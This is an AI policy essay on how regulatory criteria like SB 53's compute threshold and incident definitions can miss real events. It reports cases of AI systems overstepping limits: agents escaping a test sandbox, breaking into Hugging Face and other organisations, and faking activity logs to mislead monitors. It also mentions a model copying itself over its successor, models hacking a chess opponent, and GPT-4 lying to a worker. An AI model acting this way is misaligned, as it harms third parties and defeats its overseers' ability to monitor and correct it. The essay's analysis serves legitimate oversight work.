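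In the meantime, exporters disagreed about what the law required. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reported that Chinese firms may have used the gap to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips without licences, though officials disputed that there was a gap. In its May 31, 2026 guidance, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) maintained that Chinese-owned companies abroad had always needed licences, because that requirement predated the Diffusion Rule. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). That would be on the order of a million chips, but the estimate does not show how many came through this gap.

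The federal government can also create a gap by preempting state law, which prevents states from applying their own rules. Bommasani and colleagues describe how this happened with tobacco. After companies fought stronger proposals, including a South Dakota bill for a skull and crossbones on every pack, federal law from 1966 required only a mild warning that smoking "may be hazardous". The federal rules then overrode the states' attempts to go further.

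In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. If the ban had become law, California's SB 53 might never have taken effect. Preemption can be worthwhile if the national rule is better or if conflicting state rules do real harm. But if Congress set a threshold of 10^26 in federal law and stopped states from setting a different one, California could not lower its own even if the evidence supported doing so. Anyone who proposes preemption should therefore explain what companies would do under the federal rule alone.

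### How costly it is to undo a first choice

Bommasani and colleagues argue that early choices last, and their main example is internet security. Researchers had documented 339 computer crimes by 1976, long before the Morris worm, and had proposed ways to make systems safer. At that stage, a small community could have changed the internet's design. By 2002, a study for the US military found that internet providers, businesses, governments, copyright owners and users all had a stake in the internet. Changing its basic design then required many of them to act together.

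The costs are harder to establish. The California report puts the damage to the United States at "millions of dollars annually" but also cites consumer losses of 0.9 to 4.1 percent of GDP, which would be hundreds of billions. Some early choices can also be repaired without rebuilding the internet, even two decades late. In 2015 much of the web still sent pages unencrypted, but within a few years most pages were encrypted, after a nonprofit began giving away the necessary certificates and browsers started labeling unencrypted sites as insecure.

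An early choice becomes harder to undo as more people build on it. The Bureau could rewrite its chip limits after a year because one agency controlled them, although Nvidia had to write off products. The 10^26 definition is harder to change because several legislatures have adopted it and companies have written their compliance plans around it. Publishing model weights is even harder to undo because nobody can recall the copies. Drafters should therefore worry most about rules that affect irreversible decisions, and can experiment more freely with reporting duties that a later legislature can drop.

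### Whether market forces matter more than policy

A sceptic could reply that these effects are small compared with the money involved, and that companies will build the most capable models they can afford while rules change only the details. Nvidia's annual revenue rose from $27 billion to $130 billion in the two years to January 2025, while the United States barred it from selling its best chips to China. The cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year under every kind of policy.

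The sceptic is probably right about the overall pace. None of the evidence here shows that a law has slowed frontier AI worldwide, and a forecast of how capable models will be in 2028 should start from spending and algorithmic progress. But whether a criterion works depends on its details. A slower link put the H800 outside the 2022 limit, and a few percent less compute can put a model outside SB 53's definition of a frontier model. Companies can spend more on finding such details when more money is at stake.

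Companies respond more strongly to rules that cost them more. The chip limits threatened to cut Nvidia off from a whole market, and it redesigned its products within weeks. The French labour laws cost firms a few percent of their wage bill and produced a visible cluster of firms just below the size threshold. SB 53's lighter duties mostly require publishing information, so they give a large developer little reason to change a model. Stronger rules, such as a cap on research compute, would give companies far more reason to look for ways to avoid them.

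### Finding the cheapest way out

Paz suggests that regulators should ask how a rule will change behaviour as well as how risky a system is. For each criterion, a drafter can list the ways a company could stop being covered, estimate what each would cost, and pick out the cheapest. The drafter can then ask whether the world would be safer if every company took it.

| Criterion | Cheapest way to stop being covered | Result if everyone takes it |
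|---|---|---|
| Chip limit of 2022 | Slow the link between chips | Little safer, because buyers can still train strong models |
| Chip limit of 2023 | Cut processing power but keep memory fast | Somewhat safer, because training gets harder but inference does not |
| Limit on chips rented to Chinese-owned firms | Rent from several unlinked data centres | Somewhat safer at first, less so as training becomes more efficient |
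| Training-compute threshold | Train with slightly less compute or better methods | No safer, because the models are just as capable |
| Revenue threshold | Delay sales and use the best model internally | Possibly less safe, because outsiders learn less about the model |
| Capability threshold | Remove the dangerous ability | Safer, unless the developer only hides the ability from the tests |
| Special rules for driverless cars | Sell the car as driver assistance, with a person responsible | Safer only if that person keeps watching the road |

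If the easiest way to avoid a rule leaves the danger in place, the drafter can make that harder to do or change the criterion so that the easiest way to avoid the rule is something the law is meant to encourage. The January 2026 chip rule does the first by excluding chips made specially for China. A capability threshold does the second if the tests are good, because a developer can then avoid the duties only by making the model less dangerous.

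Drafters will miss some ways around a rule because companies know their own products better. Asking companies in advance helps but gives them time to prepare. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) argues that delaying the 2022 rule by six months would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment. The agency instead put the rule into force quickly, invited comments and used them in the 2023 revision. A legislature that cannot revise a rule so easily could pay independent engineers to look for loopholes in a draft before voting on it.

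## Testing a criterion against real incidents: California's SB 53

Engineers can search a draft rule for loopholes, and drafters can also check whether it would have caught past incidents. California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, and by July there was a serious incident to test it against. The state concluded that the law did not require the developer to report the incident.

### What developers must report

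Besides publishing information about their models, frontier developers must report any "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

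- Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights without permission, or alters or copies them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

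Under SB 53, a risk is catastrophic only if the possible harm exceeds 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The harm must also come from a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

The report can be very short. It gives the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a brief description, and whether it involved internal use of a model.

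### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where people share AI models and datasets. On July 16, 2026, it disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI announced that the attack had come from its own agents, which ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model it had not released.

OpenAI had been testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off the safety filters that normally block cyberattacks and confined the models to an environment with no internet access. The models used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to look for the answers to the test. Nobody had told them to leave the test environment or attack another company. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Hugging Face on its own detected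 and stopped the intrusion, days before OpenAI connected it to the test.

More details came out in late August, when METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, published an investigation. About 1,200 agents had found a shared message board and about 700 had joined the attack, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Agents had also faked parts of their activity logs. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) note in *AISN #79* that Anthropic's agents, like OpenAI's, had hacked outside companies from internal environments that were supposed to be secure.

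### Applying the four categories

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, checked the incident against each category soon after OpenAI's announcement. Three categories require more actual harm than the incident caused. OpenAI arguably lost control of its models, but nobody was hurt and the financial damage was limited. The remaining category, on deception, requires an incident to meet three conditions at once.

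The models may have deceived OpenAI, since they broke out of their restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers. But they may simply have used every available means to solve the task. When Arnold and Llerena wrote, the public did not know whether the models had tried to hide what they were doing. The faked logs make the case for deception much stronger, because they could mislead the people monitoring the models.

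The incident also had to happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour. KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena disagree, and their reading fits the wording better because the law excludes only evaluations designed to make a model deceive its developer. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking in a closed environment.

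Arnold and Llerena think increased catastrophic risk is the hardest condition to meet, because a break-in with limited losses is far less severe than mass casualties. One can reasonably argue that the break-in meets this condition, because SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes unsupervised cyberattacks and evading a developer's control, and the models did both. But the definition also requires a foreseeable and material risk of harm on a very large scale, and one break-in doesn't clearly show that this risk has grown.

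At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, testified that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. METR and Redwood had not yet published their findings. New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident in the same words, so their laws would raise the same doubts.

### The compute line as a separate gap

SB 53 requires reports only on incidents involving models above its compute threshold of 10^26 operations, though it encourages developers to report incidents involving other general-purpose models. A smaller model could therefore cause an incident that fits one of the four descriptions, and the developer could lawfully choose not to report it.

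This gap needs its own remedy, because an incident is reportable only if it fits one of the four categories and involves a model that meets the compute threshold. If the July incident failed both tests, lowering the threshold or improving the categories alone would not have made it reportable.

It is unclear whether the compute line also excluded the July incident. The Office of Emergency Services cited the type of incident, not the size of the models, to explain its position. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the hearing, said it was "no secret" that no frontier company met SB 53's "thresholds" when the law passed. Mission Local took this to mean the incident-reporting thresholds, but Bauer-Kahan may have meant the compute line. Outsiders can't tell whether the line excluded the incident without OpenAI's training compute totals.

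Anthropic's case is clearer because its co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed in December that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 were below SB 53's compute threshold. If one of those models escaped Anthropic's control and injured someone, the law would not require a report.

### Wording the legislature removed

The July 2025 version of SB 53 would have dealt with the July incident much better than the law does. The table compares the two, using the description of the earlier text in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).

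| Part of the rule | Draft of July 2025 | Law as passed |
|---|---|---|
| Theft or alteration of model weights | Reportable without any harm | Reportable only if it leads to death or injury |
| Loss of control | Reportable if it causes death, injury or damage to rights in money or property | Reportable only if it causes death or injury |
| Deception of the developer | Reportable outside an evaluation designed to elicit it | Must also show materially increased catastrophic risk |
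| Catastrophic harm | More than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage |
| Models covered | Any general-purpose model from a covered developer | Only models above 10^26 operations |

Under the draft, OpenAI would probably have had to report the break-in. The faked logs would have supported a finding of deception, with no need to show a greater risk of catastrophe. Hugging Face's costs might also have counted as damage to money or property. The draft would have covered OpenAI models of any size, as long as the company had trained at least one model above the threshold.

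Legislators narrowed this wording in response to opponents, giving up a broader definition to get the bill passed. In September 2025, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recorded that amendments had limited some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm". The failure therefore can't be blamed on a lack of foresight or on the growth of AI capability.

### Three design errors

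The first lesson is that reporting requirements should not depend on harm having occurred. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of a frontier model, SB 53 would not require a report until someone was hurt. By then it might be too late to change passwords, warn likely targets or find the copies. Arnold and Llerena also point out that the government would learn little new from a report on mass deaths or enormous damage.

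A reporting rule should also avoid conditions that only an investigation can establish. OpenAI announced its role on July 21, so a 15-day deadline would have expired by August 5 at the latest. METR and Redwood published their findings weeks later. OpenAI may have known about the faked logs sooner, but a developer that doesn't look for deception may never "discover" a critical safety incident, so its 15 days may never start. A better trigger would be something staff can see on the first day, such as a model connecting to a system it had no permission to use.

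The third error is to tie the main duties to a model's release. OpenAI did not need a transparency report for its unreleased model, even though the model was more capable than those on sale and OpenAI was running it without the usual filters. Arnold and Llerena expect the gap between internal and public models to grow, partly because companies will use their best models for their own research first.

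SB 53 does require large developers to explain in their published plans how they manage the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. They must also send the state a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. But SB 53 doesn't set a minimum standard for those assessments. Arnold and Llerena warn that a company has a reason to skip or weaken its assessments when a duty to report depends on them.

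Even a mandatory report on the July incident might have given the state little information. Officials would want to know how hard the environment was to escape, what instructions the models had, how quickly OpenAI noticed and whether there had been earlier warnings. SB 53 doesn't require a report to include any of this. OpenAI has acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May, according to Mission Local, but it limited METR and Redwood's investigation to the 18 days from June 26 to July 13. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked or how it had responded.

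### The case for narrow reporting

The Office of Emergency Services defended SB 53 to Mission Local, arguing that the law has a narrower purpose than collecting reports of all security breaches at AI companies. A broad rule could overwhelm officials with trivial reports. If a developer ran a million agent tasks a day and an agent broke a restriction in one of every 10,000, requiring a report of each violation would produce 100 reports a day from that company alone. These numbers are invented, but METR has found that models routinely try to cheat on its hardest tests.

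Reporting has other drawbacks. Writing a report takes staff away from containing the incident, and the report may reveal trade secrets or software flaws that nobody has fixed yet. A broad rule can also make a careful company look worse than a careless one, because a company that investigates thoroughly finds more to report.

Arnold and Llerena suggest ways to reduce these drawbacks without making harm a condition for reporting. A company could send a short notice at once and a full account after it has dealt with the incident. It could report less urgent events periodically, and the law could let it combine them and remove identifying details. Minimum standards for risk assessments would stop careless companies from gaining an advantage by not looking for problems. SB 53 already addresses confidentiality by exempting incident reports from California's public records law.

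The public learned about the attack on Hugging Face without a compulsory report, which a defender of the law could also cite. But Hugging Face disclosed the attack first, which left OpenAI less choice about whether to explain its part. In early September, Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the May hijacking of a German website, which OpenAI had not disclosed. If other companies have kept similar incidents secret, outsiders cannot know how many there have been.

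Narrow reporting also works against SB 53's purpose. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, presents the law as a way to gather evidence about AI risks before legislators commit to stronger rules. Companies design their own safety practices, and the state checks their claims. That approach is sensible when nobody knows which rules will work, but it depends on the state getting the evidence. The report lists better information on serious incidents among the things California still needs.

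### Proposed repairs

In November 2026, California's Government Operations Agency published *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a review of the state's AI safety laws. In a summary, the Governor refers to "dozens of recent incidents" in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms. The review recommends wider incident reporting and independent testing during training, development and deployment. Companies would also need verified shutdown plans for their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

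OpenAI's leaders have also called for the state to strengthen SB 53 since the break-in, although they opposed SB 1047, the stricter bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, believes SB 1047 would have covered the July incident.

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced the most direct fix, AB 1, on December 7, 2026. The bill would expand the definition of a critical safety incident to include the summer's loss-of-control incidents (Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act*, 2026). Developers would have 24 hours to report an incident, or one hour if lives were at imminent risk. They would have to assess a frontier model for catastrophic risk before using it internally, and again before release.

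AB 1 would also lower the compute threshold to 10^25 operations. Its strongest duties would apply to developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development. Mowshowitz supports the bill but expects its drafters to fix some technical problems first.

The largest new obligation for these developers would be to accept "embedded evaluators", independent assessors whom the state assigns to a company. They could examine internal models long before release, which nobody can do through a public report. In the July case, OpenAI decided which outsiders could investigate and what they could examine. Evaluators who answered to the state would be harder to restrict. If they had been at OpenAI in May, with the skill and access to read the company's logs, they might have noticed the irregular activity before the attack. But evaluators who spend years alongside a company's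 staff may come to accept its habits as normal.

### The July incident under AB 1

The table shows how the two sets of criteria would apply to the July incident. The deadlines are calculated as if OpenAI discovered the incident on July 21, the day the company announced it.

| Question | SB 53 | AB 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Does the rule cover the models? | Only above 10^26 operations | Only above 10^25 operations |
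| Is the incident reportable? | No, according to the state | Yes, if the models are covered |
| When is the report due? | August 5, if one were required | July 22 |
| Must the developer assess the unreleased model before internal use? | The developer's own plan decides | Yes |
| Who can investigate from inside? | Outsiders whom the developer admits | Evaluators whom the state assigns |
| Can the state order the developer to disclose more? | SB 53's reporting rules include no such order | Yes, through an emergency order |

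AB 1 would therefore fix most of what went wrong in July. It would also let the state get answers that don't fit into a first report. The one-hour deadline would not have applied, because the break-in put no lives at imminent risk.

The improvement to the compute threshold is less likely to last. As training becomes more efficient, a model as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol will eventually take fewer than 10^25 operations to train. An escape by such a model could then go unreported, however well the bill defined an incident.

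The 24-hour deadline also depends on what counts as discovering an incident. For OpenAI, the 24 hours might have started in May if noticing irregular activity is enough, or not until July if the developer must first understand what happened. The final text should define discovery, perhaps as the point when staff first have reason to suspect that a model has left its permitted environment.

Passing this test is not strong evidence that AB 1 will cover the next serious incident. Its drafters expanded the definition with the summer's incidents in mind, so it was likely to cover them.

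### Running a draft rule on ten incidents

A legislature can test a rule more thoroughly by collecting ten past incidents and near misses before it votes. People who did not write the rule decide which of them should be reported to the state. The drafters then apply the rule's exact words to each one and count the misses (incidents that should be reported but aren't) and the false alarms (reports the state doesn't need).

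The table tests SB 53 and two invented alternatives against real incidents. The broad rule covers any case where a model deceives someone or breaks a restriction. The access rule covers any case where a model reaches the internet or another organisation's computers without permission. The incidents come from KQED, Mission Local, Arnold and Llerena, and the Assembly committee's September 2025 analysis.

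| Incident | Should the state hear of it? | SB 53 | Broad rule | Access rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI agents hijack a German website | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic's models enter outside organisations' systems | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Meta's models do the same | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| An unreleased OpenAI model escapes its test environment and posts to the website GitHub | Yes | Probably not | Yes | Yes |
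| An early Claude Mythos, asked to escape a test system, goes further than asked and reaches the wider internet | Yes | Probably not | Yes | Yes |
| A model fakes a screenshot to pass a METR test | No | No | Yes | No |
| A model due for replacement copies itself over its successor in an experiment | No | No | Yes | No |
| Models that are losing at chess hack the opposing program in a study | No | No | Yes | No |
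| GPT-4, during a test, lies to a worker to get past a website's check for bots | No | No | Yes | Possibly |

SB 53 probably misses all six incidents that the state should hear about, but raises no false alarms. The broad rule catches all six and raises four false alarms. The access rule also catches all six and raises at most one false alarm, depending on whether getting past a check for bots counts as access without permission. Some judgements in the second column are debatable. For example, some people would also want a report on the GPT-4 incident, because GPT-4 deceived a real person.

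The access rule does well partly because it was easy to write with the list in view. To avoid this, drafters could write the rule using five of the incidents and test it on the other five. They should also add kinds of incident missing from the list, such as the theft of model weights that nobody has yet misused. The access rule would miss such a theft if the hacker were human.

Ten incidents are also too few to show that a rule is reliable. A rule that misses 39 percent of serious incidents still has about a 5 percent chance of catching six in a row (0.61^6 ≈ 0.05). Missing all six is much more informative, because a rule that catches half of such incidents would miss six in a row less than 2 percent of the time. These figures assume that the six are typical of serious incidents and independent of one another, but several happened at the same company in the same few months.

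How many false alarms are acceptable depends on what happens after a report. A broad rule makes sense if the developer only has to send a few lines, because four unnecessary reports do far less harm than one missed break-in. If a report leads to a full investigation or an emergency order, the state should use a narrower rule for that second step.

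## Choosing a rule when forecasts disagree

Past incidents can reveal gaps in a draft rule, but the rule also has to work in the future. Informed people disagree about whether AI will surpass every human expert next year or decades from now, and a legislature can't wait for them to agree.

### How far apart the forecasts are

Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have put superintelligence at least the better part of a decade away. By November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), Patel expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. AI's sudden success in mathematics was a major reason for the change. Patel argues that AI research rewards the same persistent search through well-defined problems as mathematics does, and needs less new theory.

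In Patel's interview *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind gives 2040 as his median date for full automation. He sees a 10 to 20 percent chance that, within three years, AI systems doing AI research on a fixed stock of chips will make roughly ten years of progress in six months. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts that chance above 50 percent. The safety researcher Paul Christiano sees a one-in-three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year, according to Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*.

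Forecasts also depend heavily on the question asked. Sarma and colleagues cite a large survey of AI researchers whose median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047. The median date for the full automation of labour, which also requires businesses to adopt the machines, was 2116. Those dates were 13 and 48 years earlier than the medians in a survey taken one year before.

Individual forecasters also change their minds. Kokotajlo's median for AI that can do virtually everything as well as top humans was 2028 in April 2025 and 2030 that November, according to Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. A year later, Kokotajlo expected superintelligence in 2027. A statute based on Kokotajlo's forecasts alone would have needed rewriting twice in under two years.

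Agreement between rival forecasters doesn't guarantee that they are right either. Kokotajlo wrote the *Asterisk* essay with people who expect much slower change, and they all thought AI would probably still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. Less than a year after they published it, AI agents took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics.

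A legislature that plans for 2040 might set a compute threshold and leave it unchanged for ten years, but the threshold would soon be useless if Kokotajlo is right. A legislature that plans for 2027 might halt most AI research, which would deny the public the benefits for over a decade if Erdil is right. Even Erdil's estimate of 10 to 20 percent is too high to ignore, and he and Kokotajlo agreed that either of their probabilities calls for a serious plan.

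### Looking for a rule that rarely fails badly

In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of RAND developed a method for decisions under "deep uncertainty", in which the people deciding cannot agree on how the world works, how likely each outcome is or how to value the outcomes. Their method, robust decision-making, starts with candidate policies rather than the probabilities that ordinary cost-benefit analysis needs. Analysts run each policy through a large number of simulated futures, look for the conditions in which it fails, change it to deal with those failures and run it again. They want a policy that does acceptably well in most futures, even if it is not the best in any of them.

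The book's example concerns economic growth and pollution over a century. Policies that fixed the pace of pollution cuts in advance did badly in many futures. A policy that set a near-term target but relaxed it if costs rose too high did better.

For a compute threshold, the simulated futures would combine different rates of algorithmic progress with different delays in amending the law. Suppose a dangerous capability initially requires 10^27 FLOP. If that requirement falls at least tenfold a year and an amendment takes more than a year, a threshold of 10^26 fails before the legislature can amend it. Drafters can respond, for instance by making amendments faster, without agreeing on how likely such rapid progress is.

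### An illustrative choice between three rules

Robust decision-making often compares policies by their regret, which is a policy's loss in a given future minus the loss of the best available policy in that future. The table applies this to three rules, using illustrative losses that combine the burden on harmless developers with the harm from dangerous models that each rule misses.

| Rule | Loss if progress slows | Loss at the current pace | Loss if progress accelerates | Largest regret | Average loss at equal odds |
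|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed line | 1 | 5 | 9 | 5 | 5 |
| Lower line, reviewed yearly | 3 | 3 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Relative line | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3.7 |

If progress accelerates, the fixed line has a loss of 9 and the best rule has a loss of 4, so the fixed line's regret is 5. A legislature that wants to minimise its largest regret would choose the reviewed line. A legislature that considers the three futures equally likely and wants the lowest average loss would choose the relative line.

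The two methods give different results because they treat the relative line's poor performance under slow progress differently. If progress slows, the relative line has a loss of 4, against 1 for the fixed line. Its good result under acceleration makes up for this in an average but does not reduce its largest regret.

Disagreements between forecasters matter here only when they change which line has the lowest average loss. The reviewed line and the relative line do equally well at the current pace. The reviewed line is better by 1 if progress slows and worse by 2 if it accelerates, so its average loss is lower only if a slowdown is more than twice as likely as an acceleration. Someone who puts acceleration at 50 percent should therefore prefer the relative line. Someone who puts it at 20 percent should prefer the reviewed line only if they think a slowdown is more than 40 percent likely.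 The fixed line has the lowest average loss only if a slowdown is more likely than not, and hardly any of these forecasters would accept that.

When options are compared by their largest regret, however, the winner can depend on an option that nobody meant to adopt. If the legislature drops the fixed line from the list, the lowest loss in the slow future rises from 1 to 3. The relative line's largest regret then falls to 1, while the reviewed line's stays at 2, so the relative line now wins. An analyst who reports regrets should check whether removing weak options changes the winner.

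Improving a rule may be better than arguing over how to choose one. If quarterly reviews cut the reviewed line's loss under acceleration from 6 to 4, that line would do at least as well as the relative line in every future, so choosing between the two would not require agreeing on the odds.

### Signposts that start the next step

In *Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways* (2013), Marjolijn Haasnoot, Jan Kwakkel, Warren Walker and Judith ter Maat proposed a way to plan a sequence of rules, using Dutch water management as their example. Every measure stops meeting its goal under some condition, such as a certain rise in sea level. Planners may not know whether that will happen in 2040 or 2080, but they can work out which measures could come next and avoid first steps that rule out good later ones. They then watch a signpost, such as the measured sea level, and begin the next step when it reaches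 a trigger value.

The trigger has to come early enough for the next step to be ready in time. Suppose changing a compute threshold takes L years and the compute required for a capability falls by a factor of g each year. Work on the change must then start while the capability still requires g^L times the threshold. If g is 10, an agency that takes six months must start when the capability requires about three times the threshold. A legislature that takes two years must start when the capability requires a hundred times the threshold, possibly before anyone has trained a model with that much compute.

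Dean Ball, who co-wrote the case for regulating developers instead of models, has used a signpost in public. In Hyperdimensional's *How I Approach AI Policy*, Ball recalls opposing California's SB 1047 in 2024 because models could not yet reflect on their work and catch their own mistakes, and promising to reconsider if they learned to. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, that September, and within weeks Ball concluded that it had this ability. Ball supported SB 53 a year later, but it did not take effect until more than 15 months after o1's release.

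Sarma and colleagues suggest two signposts for rethinking long-timeline plans: AI systems that complete software projects lasting several weeks on their own, and AI that has substantially automated more than half of AI research. Patel reports a related figure from Anthropic, where Claude led over 26 percent of AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February. An official who checked such a figure once a year could easily miss when it passed 50 percent.

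Sarma and colleagues nevertheless warn against signposts that automatically trigger a response. AI has passed professional exams and saturated tests meant to last for years, yet policy barely changed. Thresholds are hard to specify in advance, and people dispute their meaning when a model crosses them. But no law attached duties to those exams, so the lack of response is weak evidence against triggers that do carry duties. OpenAI's cybersecurity threshold did lead the company to pause some work. A sensible compromise is to let a signpost automatically trigger mild duties, such as outside testing, but require a fresh decision before anything as drastic as halting training.

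### When a choice is hard to reverse

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) that waiting has a value of its own when a choice is irreversible and better information is coming. Their example was developing wilderness, but the reasoning also applies to a company deciding whether to publish a model's weights.

Suppose, again for illustration, that publication is worth 10 if the model is safe and −30 if it is dangerous, and that the chance of danger is 20 percent. Publishing today is worth 2 on average (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30). Six months of testing would show whether the model is safe but reduce the value of publishing a safe model to 9. The company would then publish only if the model was safe, which raises the average to 7.2 (0.8 × 9). If the tests did not show whether the model was safe and the company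 published anyway, waiting would lower the average to 1.2 (0.8 × 9 − 0.2 × 30).

The argument for waiting depends on learning something in the meantime, and it applies to regulation as well as technology. Ball's reason for caution about SB 1047 was that laws are hard to change once companies and officials have adapted to them. A legislature therefore has to consider how easily it could undo each mistake, and an unnecessary reporting duty is far easier to undo than the publication of a dangerous model.

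### Acting early to keep restraint possible

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett uses this reasoning to argue for early action. The paper lists 15 developments that could stop governments from restraining AI later, and rates five of them almost impossible to reverse, six difficult to reverse, and four reversible. The first group includes better algorithms and the training of a catastrophically dangerous model, even if it is never released. A developer could promise to delete such a model, but nobody knows how to prove to a rival country that no copy survives. The weights of the leading open models take up about a terabyte, so a copy fits on an ordinary portable drive.

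Barnett recommends preparations such as locating AI chips, keeping chip production concentrated in a few places, developing ways to monitor what chips are doing, and opening talks with China. The paper does not call for an immediate halt, but it advises governments to act before they have clear signals, since no one can tell when a point of no return is near.

Taken alone, that last argument would support acting early at any date, whatever the burden. Sarma and colleagues similarly object that one can defend every extra precaution by pointing to a possible catastrophe. Barnett's case is convincing where a preparation imposes little burden and prevents a permanent loss, as with recording where new chips go. It is weaker for the proposal to restrict small buyers from purchasing chips directly and have them rent computing power instead. That would burden universities and startups right away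 to prepare for a restriction that governments may never want.

### Building knowledge and institutions first

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, also want to keep options open, but they worry about bad regulation as much as about dangerous AI. They would avoid strict rules for now and spend heavily on the government's ability to write good ones. To build that ability, they propose reporting duties, whistleblower protection, government testing of models, better security at AI companies and higher pay for technical staff. They consider the burden on companies negligible. They say a reporting rule proposed by the Biden administration would have required about five companies to send one email every few months.

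They would spend "an almost unlimited amount" on such measures because they think even a 5 percent chance of improving how transformative AI arrives justifies the money. But they consider only money. Skilled people are also scarce, and a year that an expert spends on a useless programme is unavailable for better work.

Timing is a bigger problem. Winter and Bullock accept that building institutions takes years, so they want to start now. If Kokotajlo is right about 2027, the new institutions will not be ready. Under the essay's strategy, governments would regulate "when and if it becomes clear" that they need to, but people with the same evidence may disagree for years about whether it is clear. The strategy would be stronger with signposts that governments agree on in advance.

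Leicht's *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy* gives another reason to prepare early. Once AI can do most office work, job losses and international tension could make careful lawmaking much harder, just when legislators know enough to regulate superintelligence. Leicht thinks it is too early to write those rules and would instead protect governments' ability to make good decisions later.

California's SB 53 partly follows this approach by gathering evidence for later laws. But such a law still needs a good criterion for what companies must report, and SB 53's did not cover the July break-in at Hugging Face. Even a strategy of learning first involves decisions that are hard to undo. *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment report on the law by Scott Singer and colleagues, warns that California's early choices, including which companies to cover, will shape its handling of AI risks for years.

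### Waiting for evidence and investing in resilience

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take a third position in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society profoundly but over decades, because people and organisations adapt slowly. They argue that keeping AI under control would not require drastic policy, and that restrictions designed for superintelligence could do harm if AI turns out to be a normal technology. They recommend that governments instead reduce uncertainty and build resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm.

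Kapoor and Narayanan have since revised part of this view. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), they concede that they were too confident companies would take basic precautions, paid too little attention to dangers during development and testing, and underestimated how quickly AI could improve in fields such as cybersecurity. They now see an urgent need for policy on controlling AI agents. They still believe that problems will become visible while the damage is small, and think this year's incidents support this belief.

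The incidents support them to some extent, since before anyone was hurt, the public learned that AI agents had broken into other companies' systems. But we only know about the incidents that came to light, so they can't show that warnings always come in time. Resilience also takes time to build. A hospital that needs three years to replace its old software is well prepared for gradual progress but not for a sudden jump in hacking ability.

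Kapoor and Narayanan are now looking for early signs that they are wrong. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organisation that will regularly test whether AI agents can carry out open-ended research. In the first results, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. If reviewers began to accept such papers, people on every side of the debate would have reason to expect faster progress.

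### Which measures depend on a forecast

The three positions recommend many of the same things. In the *Asterisk* essay, forecasters who expect an intelligence explosion join Narayanan and Kapoor, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, in supporting transparency duties, independent audits, whistleblower protection and more technical expertise in government. They also agree that rapid AI progress in secret would be dangerous. Barnett recommends nearly the same list, as do Winter and Bullock. The table compares how much different measures would achieve if each position is right about AI.

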